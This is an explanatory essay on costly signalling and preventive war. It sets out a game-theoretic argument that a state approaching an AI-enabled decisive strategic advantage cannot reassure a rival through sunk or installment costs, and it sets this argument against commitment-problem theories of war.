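# Costly signals of restraint from a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage

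## A leading state, a rival that can still strike, and what a costly signal is

In international relations, a costly signal is an action that a government takes at some sacrifice to itself so that other governments will believe what it says about its intentions. The textbook examples are threats. When a government mobilises its troops or publicly vows to defend an ally, its opponent takes the threat more seriously because these actions demand more of the government than empty words would. Promises can be hard to believe too. It is unusually hard for a state on the way to overwhelming power to convince others that it will not use that power to destroy them.

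The leading state expects that within some years it will be able to impose its will on everyone else, and its rival expects this too. The rival can still do the leading state serious harm, through sabotage or open war, but it expects to lose that ability once the leading state is far enough ahead. If it is going to act, it has to do so before then. A war would hurt both states, and if the leading state means to leave the rival alone, both do better when the rival waits. But the rival cannot know what the leading state will want later, and it might not survive a mistake.

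*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this situation formally. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is power great enough for a state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position indefinitely. To have a DSA over a nuclear-armed rival, for example, the leading state would have to reduce the retaliation it could expect to a level it was willing to bear. Exploitation, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", means using a DSA to end a rival's sovereignty or its survival as a power. Restraint means not doing this even when able to. A restrained leading state may still outgrow and out-innovate its rival, and it does not have to give up the DSA.

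A preventive war is one that the rival starts now to stop the leading state from becoming stronger later. By contrast, a state that strikes pre-emptively believes it is about to be attacked. Even a leading state that is entirely peaceful today can give its rival a motive for preventive war.

Scholars of war have long studied the fear of a rising power, and advanced AI has renewed interest in it. Several American companies say they are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest point out that a small early lead in this work might compound into a large one. A state that alone possessed such systems might use them to design new weapons, mount devastating cyber-attacks or run influence operations abroad. Some writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, have claimed that this could upset nuclear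 deterrence. It is far from clear that a DSA is technically possible, but the danger of preventive war depends on what the rival believes. The fact that companies, not the government, are building the systems does little to reduce this danger. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman play at the board game Go. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

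The leading state has a selfish reason to reassure its rival. Even a war it won would probably do it serious harm, and keeping the option of destroying the rival later may not be worth the risk of war. There is some precedent for giving up such an option. Patell and Guest note that at points in the Cold War, the United States deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for stability, at the expense of its capacity to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

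### Hidden types and cheap talk

The rival may be able to count the leading state's missiles and estimate its computing power, but it cannot observe what the leading state would choose to do with a DSA. Game theorists model this uncertainty by giving a player a type, a hidden characteristic that determines what the player wants. Here the leading state is either aggressive, meaning it would gain from exploitation, or restrained, meaning it would not. The leading state knows its own type, but the rival can only estimate how likely each type is.

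Announcing that it is restrained does little to help the leading state reassure its rival, because an aggressive state would make the same announcement. It gives up nothing by doing so, and it too wants to avoid a war before its DSA arrives. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, describes the same problem with threats. A challenger who is ready to fight wants to say so and have the defender give way. But if the defender believed every claim of toughness, weak challengers would make the claim too, so the defender has to discount it. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk, but not as worthless: if officials emphasise the same aims consistently over a long period, that is some evidence, though noisy, of what their government wants.

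### How a price can make a claim believable

The standard account of costly signals comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. He borrowed some of his terms from a book on international relations by Robert Jervis. In Jervis's usage, a signal is something the sender can change, such as an applicant's education, while an index is something the sender cannot change, such as age.

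In Spence's example, applicants fall into two groups. A member of the low group is worth 1 to the employer and a member of the high group is worth 2, and the employer pays people what she expects them to be worth. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs the two groups different amounts in money, time and effort. The total cost of y units is y for a low-group applicant and y/2 for a high-group applicant.

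Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education belongs to the high group and that everyone else belongs to the low group. She therefore pays 2 to applicants who reach the threshold and 1 to the rest. Each applicant chooses between no education and exactly 1.5 units, because any other amount would add to the cost without raising the wage.

| | Wage minus cost with no education | Wage minus cost with 1.5 units |
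|---|---|---|
| Low group | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| High group | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

The low group forgoes education, the high group gets it, and the employer's belief proves correct. This is a separating equilibrium, meaning that the types reveal themselves by acting differently and nobody could gain by acting otherwise. Any threshold of e units between 1 and 2, not just 1.5, gives this result, because the low group forgoes education if 2 − e is less than 1 and the high group gets it if 2 − e/2 is more than 1.

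In a pooling equilibrium the types act alike and reveal nothing. Say that the two groups are equal in size, that the employer asks for only 0.4 units, and that she takes anyone without them for a member of the low group. Everyone now buys the 0.4 units to avoid a wage of 1. The employer learns nothing from a qualification that all the applicants have, so she pays them all the average, 1.5. After costs the low group has 1.1 and the high group 1.3. If nobody had asked for education in the first place, everyone would have had the full 1.5. (Separation can be wasteful too. The high group's 1.25 in the table is also less than 1.5, and Spence remarks that signalling may leave even the more productive applicants worse off.)

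Spence's "critical assumption" is that signalling costs less for the more productive applicants. If a unit of education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice at every threshold and the employer could not tell them apart.

Both groups in Spence's example gain the same amount by passing as productive, a wage of 2 instead of 1, so it is enough to compare their costs. More generally, a signal can separate the types only if its cost, relative to the gain from being believed, is higher for the type the receiver wants to screen out. Suppose a low-group applicant could gain 3 by passing as a high-group one, perhaps because the job would let him steal from the till. He would buy up to 3 units of education, while an honest high-group applicant, who still gains only 1, would stop at 2. No threshold would then separate them, even though each unit still costs the low group twice as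 much. Patell and Guest argue that a leading state is in much the same position when it tries to show restraint by paying a cost that it bears whether or not it later acts with restraint, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one if the rival holds back.

Slantchev's notes contain a similar calculation for threats. A challenger can escalate a crisis over some prize, and victory without a fight is worth 10 to him. If escalation costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11, the weak one ends up at −1 even when the defender gives way at once, so he never bluffs, and the defender can take escalation as proof of toughness. If escalation costs the weak challenger only 7, a successful bluff leaves him with 3. Escalation still costs him more than it costs the tough challenger, but the difference is too small to rule out bluffing, so escalation no longer proves toughness.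 The cost still reduces the risk of war. When the defender is unsure enough to consider resisting, the weak challenger breaks even on a bluff if she resists 3 times in 20, compared with half the time if escalation cost him nothing. She can therefore resist less often without inviting more bluffs.

### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals between states into two kinds. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a cost that they bear only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's example of tied hands is audience costs, the punishment that voters or other domestic groups inflict on a leader who breaks a commitment.

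In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020, final version 2021), Quek showed that this division mixes the question of whether the sender incurs the cost now or later with the question of whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Together, the two questions give four kinds of cost, and the literature had names for only two of them.

| | Due whatever the sender does later | Depends on what the sender does later |
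|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters for civilians |
| Paid later | Installment cost: keeping the base running | Tying hands: a public vow that voters will punish a leader for breaking |

Installment costs can be large. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year, compared with a total of $384 million for building the special infrastructure to hold nuclear weapons at existing airbases. But a government may be able to stop paying installment costs, a weakness that sunk costs don't have. If so, it may need a way to tie its hands to make the future payments believable.

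Bomb shelters, by contrast, are a reducible cost. The state pays for them at the start and recovers part of the expense if it goes to war as threatened, because the shelters reduce its losses. If it backs down, it recovers nothing. Quek's examples all concern threats, so the sender recovers the cost by fighting. To show restraint, the leading state would have to recover it by not exploiting its DSA. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which the leading state hands assets to a third party, gets them back if it keeps its promise and forfeits them if it does not. Tying hands would also have to penalize a different action. In Fearon's account, the penalty falls on a leader who backs down from a fight, whereas here it has to fall on a leading state that attacks its rival after promising to respect its sovereignty.

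CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), long-term accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres (installment costs) and investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). Most real actions belong to more than one kind. Mobilising troops is the usual example of a sunk cost, but it also raises the chance of winning, which makes the threat easier to carry out. If the public knows about the mobilisation, backing down will also hurt the leader politically.

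### The game between the leading state and its rival

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model and one by the political scientist Robert Powell. In their version, the leading state tries to show that it would not exploit a decisive strategic advantage, whereas the defender in Fearon's model tries to show that it would fight.

- At t0, chance draws the leading state's type, which is restrained with probability π and aggressive otherwise. Both sides know π, but only the leading state learns the result. It then chooses a signal of size m, which can be zero.
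- At t1, the rival sees the signal and either strikes or waits. A strike means preventive war and ends the game.
- At t2, if the rival has waited, the leading state has its DSA and either exploits it or abstains.

The game is a deliberately hard case for the leading state. Both sides know that the DSA will arrive if the rival waits, and that a strike always prevents it. A real rival might doubt that a DSA is possible, or that the leading state is on course for one, and Patell and Guest expect restraint to be easier to demonstrate when the rival has such doubts. In the game, the rival is unsure only about the leading state's motives, and π measures that uncertainty. In the basic version, the leading state's type is drawn at t0 and stays the same through t2, although power may change what a government wants. Only the signal holds the leading state to its word at t2. This makes the game a commitment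 problem, in which one side will later have reason to break a promise that both would now like to rely on.

Patell and Guest leave the quantities as symbols. They require only that V_D > 0 and V_B > c, so that the rival would rather fight than be exploited. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of preventive war to each side | 10 |
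| V_D | Aggressive leading state's gain from exploitation | 100 |
| V_B | Rival's loss from exploitation | 50 |
| m | Size of the signal | varies |
| π | Prior chance that the leading state is restrained | varies |

If the leading state abstains from exploitation and there is no war, both sides get 0. A war gives each side −10. Exploitation gives the rival −50, and gives the leading state 100 if it is aggressive or 0 if it is restrained. The leading state's payoffs are before any signalling cost. A restrained state in this model is indifferent between exploiting and abstaining, so even a small penalty for exploitation makes it prefer to abstain.

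The kind of signal determines when the leading state bears the cost m. For an aggressive leading state the payoffs are these:

| Kind of cost | After a preventive war | After exploitation | After abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −10 − m | 100 − m | −m |
| Installment | −10 | 100 − m | −m |
| Reducible | −10 − m | 100 − m | 0 |
| Tying hands | −10 | 100 − m | 0 |

A restrained leading state's payoffs differ only in the middle column, where it gets −m instead of 100 − m. An exploiter bears the cost under all four kinds, so the kinds differ only in the outer columns. If the rival strikes, a leading state that pays at t0 has already spent the money, while one due to pay after t1 has not yet paid when the war comes. If the leading state abstains, it avoids the cost or gets its money back only where the cost depends on its conduct.

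## The case that costs paid either way cannot show restraint

Suppose an aggressive leading state has paid a sunk cost of 5. When its DSA arrives, it gets 95 if it exploits and −5 if it abstains. Exploiting still leaves it 100 better off than abstaining, just as if it had paid nothing, so the payment does not hold it back. An installment cost would not hold it back either, because the state pays it whether or not it exploits. These two kinds of cost can therefore reassure the rival only by revealing the leading state's type, as education reveals the productive applicants in Spence's job-market model.

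Patell and Guest argue that a state cannot show restraint by making a sacrifice that is the same however it later behaves. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would always be willing to make the same sacrifice.

### What each type would pay

Suppose the rival will wait if the leading state makes a sacrifice of size m, and will strike if it does not. A restrained leading state gets −m if it makes the sacrifice and −c if it refuses, so it will accept any sacrifice up to c. An aggressive leading state also gets −c if it refuses, but if it makes the sacrifice, it gains the DSA and exploits it, for a total of V_D − m. It will therefore accept any sacrifice up to V_D + c. In the running example, the two limits are 10 and 110.

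| Sacrifice | Restrained state pays, rival waits | Aggressive state pays, rival waits | Either type refuses, rival strikes | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 95 | −10 | Both types |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | −10 | Only the aggressive type |
| 120 | −120 | −20 | −10 | Neither type |

The rival can learn that the leading state is restrained only by seeing a sacrifice that a restrained state would make and an aggressive one would refuse. No value of m is such a sacrifice. This holds even for a smaller prize, as long as the aggressive state gains something from exploitation. If V_D were 1 instead of 100, the limits would be 10 and 11, and the aggressive state could still match every offer the restrained state made.

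Part of the difficulty comes from the DSA itself. A state that attacks a strong opponent normally risks losing. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a DSA faces almost no such risk, so an aggressive state can expect to gain nearly the full value of exploitation.

Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specs, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. The researchers' time and other resources spent on getting systems to comply would be partly a sunk cost and partly an installment cost. But companies and governments want AI systems that do as they are told anyway, so a rival could not easily tell how much of the spending was a sacrifice. An aggressive government would also have plenty of use for obedient systems.

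### The proof

Patell and Guest prove the result by contradiction. They start by supposing that a separating equilibrium exists. In it, the restrained type pays m and the aggressive type pays nothing. The rival waits when it sees m and strikes when it sees nothing. (An aggressive state that expects a strike has no reason to pay some smaller amount, because the payment would only add to its losses.)

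If the aggressive state pays m, the rival takes it for a restrained state and waits. Once the aggressive state gains the DSA, it exploits it and ends up with V_D − m. If it had paid nothing, it would have ended up with −c.

- If m is less than V_D + c, then V_D − m is greater than −c. The aggressive state gains by paying, so the types do not separate.
- If m is greater than V_D + c, the aggressive state would rather have the war than pay. But m is then greater than c as well, so the restrained state would also rather have the war, and it stops sending the signal.

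If m is exactly V_D + c, the aggressive state is indifferent between paying and not paying, but the restrained state still refuses to pay. The supposed equilibrium therefore holds for no value of m.

Patell and Guest work through the two cases for a version of the game slightly more favourable to signalling. In this version, an aggressive leading state loses r if it leaves its DSA unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will build powerful AI and catch up. Such a state might prefer an early war to a future in which it has to abstain from exploiting its DSA. That preference can help to separate the types if the signal penalizes only a state that breaks its promise, but it makes no difference with a sunk cost. Once it has incurred m, the aggressive state gets V_D − m from exploitation and −r − m from abstaining, so it exploits and never incurs r.

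The proof also holds for installment costs. They differ from sunk costs only in a signaling state's payoff after a war, and in a separating equilibrium the rival does not strike a state that has signaled. The restrained type therefore still compares −m with −c, the aggressive type still compares V_D − m with −c, and the limits are still 10 and 110. Postponing the payment could even make matters worse, because an aggressive state might expect to stop paying once it had a DSA and nobody could object. The signal would then cost it less than m.

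A signal can be useful without completely separating the types, as in Slantchev's example of the challenger who could bluff despite the cost. Patell and Guest discuss only complete separation, but their payoffs for sunk costs also rule out partial separation.

If the chance that the rival waits rises by one percentage point, a restrained state gains 0.1, one hundredth of what it would lose in a war. An aggressive state gains 1.1, because it also becomes one point more likely to collect its 100. Suppose that leading states choose between a small sacrifice and a larger one that makes a strike less likely. If the larger one is worthwhile for any restrained state, it is worthwhile for every aggressive state, so only restrained states make the small one. But then the rival has no reason to strike anyone who makes the small sacrifice, and nobody has a reason to make the larger one. The only stable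 outcome is for both types to make the same sacrifice, so the rival learns nothing from it.

### Why a larger sacrifice is no better, and what the rival does instead

The payoffs in Patell and Guest's model imply that a larger gesture would not help a government whose small ones have convinced no one, although they do not make this point themselves. Only an aggressive state would find a sacrifice between 10 and 110 worth making. If the leading state gave up 50 to avoid losing 10 in a war, the rival would have good reason to suspect that it planned to exploit the peace. Such sacrifices do not occur in equilibrium, because an aggressive state that made one would reveal its intentions.

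A large sacrifice could also backfire if the rival doubts that a DSA is coming at all, a possibility the model leaves out. By going to great lengths to look harmless, the leading state might persuade the rival that it expects to become very dangerous. Patell and Guest raise a mild version of this worry about Special Access Programs, the rules under which the Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons projects. Tightening oversight of AI-derived weapons in these programs might reassure other countries, but it might also alert them that such weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh the risk, since a rule change is only weak evidence that anyone is close to a DSA. An enormous sacrifice would be stronger evidence that a DSA is close.

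The rival learns nothing from the signal, so it has to rely on what it believed beforehand. If it waits, it loses V_B with probability 1 − π, the chance that the leading state is aggressive. If it strikes, it loses c for certain. It therefore strikes when (1 − π) × V_B is greater than c, that is, when 1 − π is greater than c/V_B. In the example the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. A rival that puts the chance of aggression at 10% expects to lose 5 by waiting, so it waits, while one that puts it at 30% expects to lose 15, so it strikes. Patell and Guest derive the same threshold for the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before the DSA arrives, and the algebra is the same when the rival doubts that the current government is restrained.

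If the rival is already suspicious enough to strike, no sunk payment will change its mind, so neither type pays. If it is trusting enough to wait, both types may still pay as much as 10, because each fears that the rival would read a missing payment as a sign of aggression. That payment is wasted because the rival already trusted them enough to wait, just as the 0.4 units of education that every applicant buys are wasted in the pooling version of Spence's example.

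The 20% figure depends entirely on the illustrative values of c and V_B. If the rival would lose 45 from a preventive war, the threshold would be 90%, and only a rival nearly certain of exploitation would fight. If it would lose 500 from exploitation and only 10 from war, the threshold would be 2%. A real nuclear power's threshold is hard to estimate. Patell and Guest note that a government might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to escape a threat to its country's survival.

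Doubts about the technology raise the rival's threshold for striking. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the leading state will ever get a DSA, waiting is half as dangerous as it would be if a DSA were certain. In the example, the rival then strikes only if the chance of aggression is above 40%.

Because there is a threshold, the leading state also does not have to prove its good intentions beyond doubt. In the example, lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of aggression from 25% to 15% would be enough to prevent war. But sunk and installment costs do not lower the estimate even that far.

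### Why the same costs can show resolve

Researchers who study threats take a more favorable view of sunk costs as signals. In Fearon's 1997 model, paying a sunk cost does not make a defender more willing to fight, but it can still be informative because a defender that cares a lot about what is at stake will pay more to protect it.

Suppose two defenders each hold a piece of territory. The resolved defender values its territory at 100, and the unresolved defender values its own at 10. If a challenge leads to war, each has an even chance of keeping its territory, and fighting costs 10. Giving way yields 0. The resolved defender would fight, because its expected payoff from fighting is 50 − 10 = 40. The unresolved defender would give way, because its expected payoff from fighting is 5 − 10 = −5.

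| | Payoff if challenged | Payoff if the challenger backs off | Most it would pay to be believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved defender | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Unresolved defender | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Any payment between 10 and 60 separates the resolved defender from the unresolved one. If the resolved defender pays 30 and the challenger backs off, it has 70 left, compared with the 40 it could expect from a war. The unresolved defender would lose 20 by making the same payment, so it does not make it. The signal works because the defender telling the truth gains more from being believed than the one lying. The reverse holds when a leading state claims to be restrained, since a lying state then has more to gain from being believed.

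Leaders do not bluff in the equilibria of Fearon's model because a resolved leader can choose a payment too large for an unresolved one to match. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, gives the same account of how sunk costs reveal resolve, and adds that their role is purely informational, because money already spent does not affect the later decision whether to go to war. This matters little for a threat, since a resolved state is willing to fight anyway. But an aggressive leading state needs a reason not to exploit its DSA, and a sunk cost does not provide one.

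Pure sunk costs are rare, and Slantchev can suggest few examples besides military exercises far from a potential war zone. Mobilisation is not a pure sunk cost because it also strengthens a state's forces. That strength helps a state that is making a threat, but it is a drawback for a leading state trying to show restraint, since the same forces might help it exploit its DSA later. The leading state would do better to choose a sacrifice that makes exploitation harder, but the cost would then depend partly on what it planned to do.

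There is some evidence that people treat sunk costs as a sign of resolve. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved they judged a state to be. The members differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. In Quek's online experiments with a national sample of American adults, low sunk costs made a signal no more credible than no cost at all, while high ones made it much more credible. The pattern was the same for installment costs.

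The historical evidence that costly threats work better is weaker. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser reviews a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who argues that American threats have become less effective because using force has become cheap for the United States. By her count, six of eleven American attempts to coerce an opponent succeeded during the Cold War (55%), compared with two of eight afterwards (25%). Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes, including a 1953 nuclear threat against China, because he says there is no evidence that Chinese officials ever received it. If those three are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser's own explanation for the poor record of powerful states is that their targets resist to discourage further demands, knowing that a powerful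 state cannot credibly promise to restrain itself.

None of this evidence concerns restraint, and even experiments that tested promises of restraint would need careful interpretation, because they would measure whether people believe a signal rather than whether it is reliable. Suppose a rival's officials followed the rule that Quek found among American adults and trusted any sufficiently large sacrifice. An aggressive leading state could then win their trust with a sacrifice of anything less than 110. The rival would hold back and the sacrifice would help prevent a war, but only by misleading the side with more to lose from being wrong.

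### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Patell and Guest assume, without arguing for it, that war has the same cost, c, for both types of leading state. The result changes if the costs differ enough. Suppose war costs a restrained state c_R and an aggressive one c_A. The restrained state will accept a signaling cost of up to c_R, and the aggressive state will accept one of up to V_D + c_A. There is a signaling cost that only the restrained state will accept if c_R is greater than V_D + c_A. This means the extra cost of war to the restrained state, compared with the aggressive one, must be larger than the aggressive state's whole gain from exploitation.

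In the example, c_A is 10 and V_D is 100, so c_R would have to be more than 110. If it is 120, a sacrifice of 115 separates the types. The restrained state prefers losing 115 to losing 120, while the aggressive state would end up with −15 if it made the sacrifice and −10 if it fought. But the restrained state ends up only 5 better off than if it had fought, and even the smallest sacrifice that works would leave it only about 10 better off. If the leading state is aggressive, the war still happens, because the lack of a sacrifice reveals its type to the rival.

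The example requires war to be eleven times as bad for a restrained government as for an aggressive one. The same missiles would land on the same cities under either government, so most of that difference would have to come from how much each government minded. A restrained government might well care more about casualties, both its own and the rival's, than an aggressive one that would accept millions of deaths, but such a large difference seems implausible. If the aggressive state's prize is permanent dominance, V_D may be larger than any difference that comes from attitudes to casualties. The condition is easier to meet if the aggressive state would gain only a little from exploitation.

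The restrained type may also have more at stake than the model suggests, because a preventive war would deprive it of the long peaceful lead it hoped for. Patell and Guest observe that a state might do better by using powerful AI to outgrow its competitors than by ruling as a tyrant. Suppose the direct damage from war is 10 for both types, and a long peaceful lead is worth 150 to a restrained government but only 20 to an aggressive one. The aggressive government gains another 100 if it exploits its DSA. The restrained state would then accept a cost of up to 160 to avoid war and the aggressive one up to 130, so a signal costing between 130 and 160 would separate them. In the model's terms, the loss of the peaceful lead is part of the cost of war, so c_R is 160 and c_A is 30.

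This seems the most promising way to argue that sunk costs can signal restraint, since would-be conquerors don't necessarily want their future more than peaceful governments want theirs. But it requires an aggressive government to care rather little about prosperity, because an aggressive state with a DSA could have the growth and the new medicines as well as the conquests. If both types value a peaceful lead equally, that value raises both limits by the same amount, and the aggressive state's limit stays 100 higher.

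The rival would also have to know roughly how strongly each possible government felt, which it could not observe. Real governments also probably come in more than two types. If some aggressive governments are more ambitious than others, a very costly signal deters the mildly aggressive ones first. The government with the largest V_D, which the rival most needs to detect, is the last to stop sending the signal.

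The signal could also cost the two types different amounts, as in Spence's example. A restrained state will accept a cost of at most 10, so to deter an aggressive state, the same gesture would have to cost it more than 110. That is a factor of more than eleven, whereas a factor of two was enough in Spence's example. Scrapping weapons that are useful only for conquest might come close to that ratio, since a restrained state would lose little. But scrapping them hurts an aggressive state because it can no longer use them for conquest. Such a sacrifice works by making exploitation harder or less rewarding, which a cost paid either way cannot do.

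Finally, the model gives the rival only two options, waiting or a war that is certain to stop the DSA. If a strike instead succeeds only with probability s, and an aggressive state exploits its DSA when the strike fails, war threatens that state's ambitions less. It will then accept a cost of at most c + s × V_D to avoid war. With an even chance of success, this limit falls from 110 to 60.

A lower chance of success also makes the rival less willing to strike. In the example, a strike with less than a 20% chance of stopping the DSA is not worth its cost to the rival, even if the rival is certain that the leading state is aggressive. At 20%, the aggressive state would still pay up to 30, three times the restrained state's limit. So if the rival has any reason to strike at all, the aggressive state would pay far more than the restrained state would.

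The result is much weaker if the rival would respond to a missing signal with something milder than war. Suppose the rival would impose sanctions that reduce the leading state's payoff by 10 but don't stop it from gaining the DSA. An aggressive state would get its 100 whether or not the rival believed it, so it would accept a loss of only 10 to avoid the sanctions, the same as a restrained state. A fairly small difference between the types could then make a signal informative.

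## The case that the obstacle is future power, not hidden motives

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival is afraid because it cannot see what the leading state wants. Many scholars of war would say it has reason to be afraid even if it could. Suppose both governments are completely open with each other. The leading state wants a larger share of whatever they are competing over, as most states do, but it also wants to avoid a war. It sincerely offers its rival a fair division today. Once it has a DSA, that division will no longer suit it, and nobody will be able to make it keep its word. If both sides foresee this, the rival may prefer to fight now.

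### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from finding a peaceful deal that both sides prefer to war. Such a deal should always exist, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

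One of Fearon's answers is private information. He recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about the balance of forces, but it could not settle the matter by announcing its army's strength, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

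Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when the two states agree about everything else. On his account, preventive war happens because the growing state cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, and differences in growth alone would not cause it.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argued that researchers had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they keep fighting.

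Powell also discusses Britain's path to war with Germany. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the senior official at the Foreign Office thought Hitler might expand eastwards, but warned against jumping to conclusions. A few days before the war began, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him. Britain knew more about Hitler's aims in 1939 than in 1938, and what it had learned made war more likely. This is good evidence that better information does not always bring peace, but weaker evidence that motives don't matter, since Britain changed its policy because of how it saw Hitler's motives.

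### An illustrative power shift

In an example with made-up numbers, the leading state and its rival are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, and each values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream of prizes is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

If the rival fights now, it can expect half of the stream, worth 5, minus k, its losses from the war. If it waits a year, the leading state will have a decisive strategic advantage and will leave it only 0.02 a year.

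At best, peace gives the rival the entire prize this year, worth 1, and 0.02 a year after that. The later income will be worth 0.2 next year, or 0.18 today, so peace is worth at most 1.18. The rival does better by fighting if 5 − k is more than 1.18, or k is less than 3.82, so it would fight even if the war cost it three quarters of what it stood to win.

Suppose k is 2 for each side. War then leaves both with 3, while a permanent even split would give both 5. The leading state would gladly sign an agreement to split the prize evenly, but a year later it could have 0.98 a year instead of 0.5. The rival knows this, so it rejects an agreement that would have made both sides better off. Giving the rival more in advance does not solve the problem, because the leading state has already offered everything there is to divide this year. It could perhaps hand over lasting assets such as territory,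 but with a DSA it could take them back.

### Powell's general condition

Powell gives a condition that covers this case and many others. Write B for the value of the whole stream, δ for the discount factor, M₁ for what the leading state can secure by fighting and M₂ for what the rival can secure. The two sides cannot avoid a fight if

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how much the leading state's power grows. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the leading state and its rival would together save by not fighting. With k at 2 for each of them, M₁ is 3 now and 9.8 next year, so the left side is 8.82 − 3 = 5.82. The right side is 10 − 6 = 4. The shift is larger than the surplus, so the rival fights.

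M₁(now) appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out, so the leading state's own losses in a war today do not affect whether the rival attacks. Even a leading state that fears war above all else may be unable to prevent it, because fearing war now does not commit it to keeping a bargain next year.

Powell traces two other routes to war to the same condition. A state that would gain from striking first gives up that advantage if it negotiates. A state that concedes a strategic position, such as the Golan Heights, faces a stronger opponent in the next round of bargaining. In a model Powell examines, a series of small concessions does not lead to war as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. A decisive strategic advantage would shift the balance much more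 than that.

When states are very patient, the shift in power needed to cause a preventive war under Powell's condition depends on d, the share of the prize that a war destroys. The rival fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys a third, the fall has to be more than 50 points, which is impossible for a rival that starts with a 50% chance of winning. A war as destructive as a nuclear exchange might therefore seem never to be worth starting.

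A DSA undermines this result. Powell assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war now, so even a much stronger state gains something by buying its opponent off. If war in the example destroys 40% of the prize whenever it comes, the rival can expect 3 from fighting now. After the shift, the leading state could win 98% of the prize by force, but the war would leave it with only 0.588 a year. It would do just as well under a settlement that gave the rival 0.412 a year. Peace would then be worth up to 4.71 to the rival, so the rival would wait. But if the leading state has a DSA and can win almost without loss, it has no reason to offer that much. Peace is again worth only 1.18 to the rival, so the rival fights.

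The leading state's growth is less dangerous in itself than the rival's loss of any way to make a later war painful. The leading state could become much richer and better armed without giving its rival a reason to strike, as long as attacking the rival would still be ruinous.

Powell also describes a motive for war that does not depend on a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its opponent indefinitely but find the expense intolerable. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. A rival might reason the same way if it had to spend a large part of its income every year to keep the leading state from gaining a DSA.

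### Slow shifts, and shifts that everyone can see

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that a relatively slow shift in power can cause preventive war if it continues for long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay. Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so it suggests that a gradual shift is safe.

Small changes to the example show how this can happen. Suppose the rival's share falls from 50% to 2% over four years instead of one and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only the rival bears a cost of war.

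| Year | Rival's share if it fights, before the cost of war | War pays, looking one year ahead, if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 2% | No further shift |

If k is 1, no single year's change is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition. But by year 4 the leading state will be able to secure 9.8 by force, which is worth 6.43 today. Any peace that lasts until then has to leave the leading state at least that much, so the rival can expect at most 3.57 from peace. Fighting now is worth 4 to the rival, so it would strike if it looked four years ahead, though it would wait if it looked only one year ahead.

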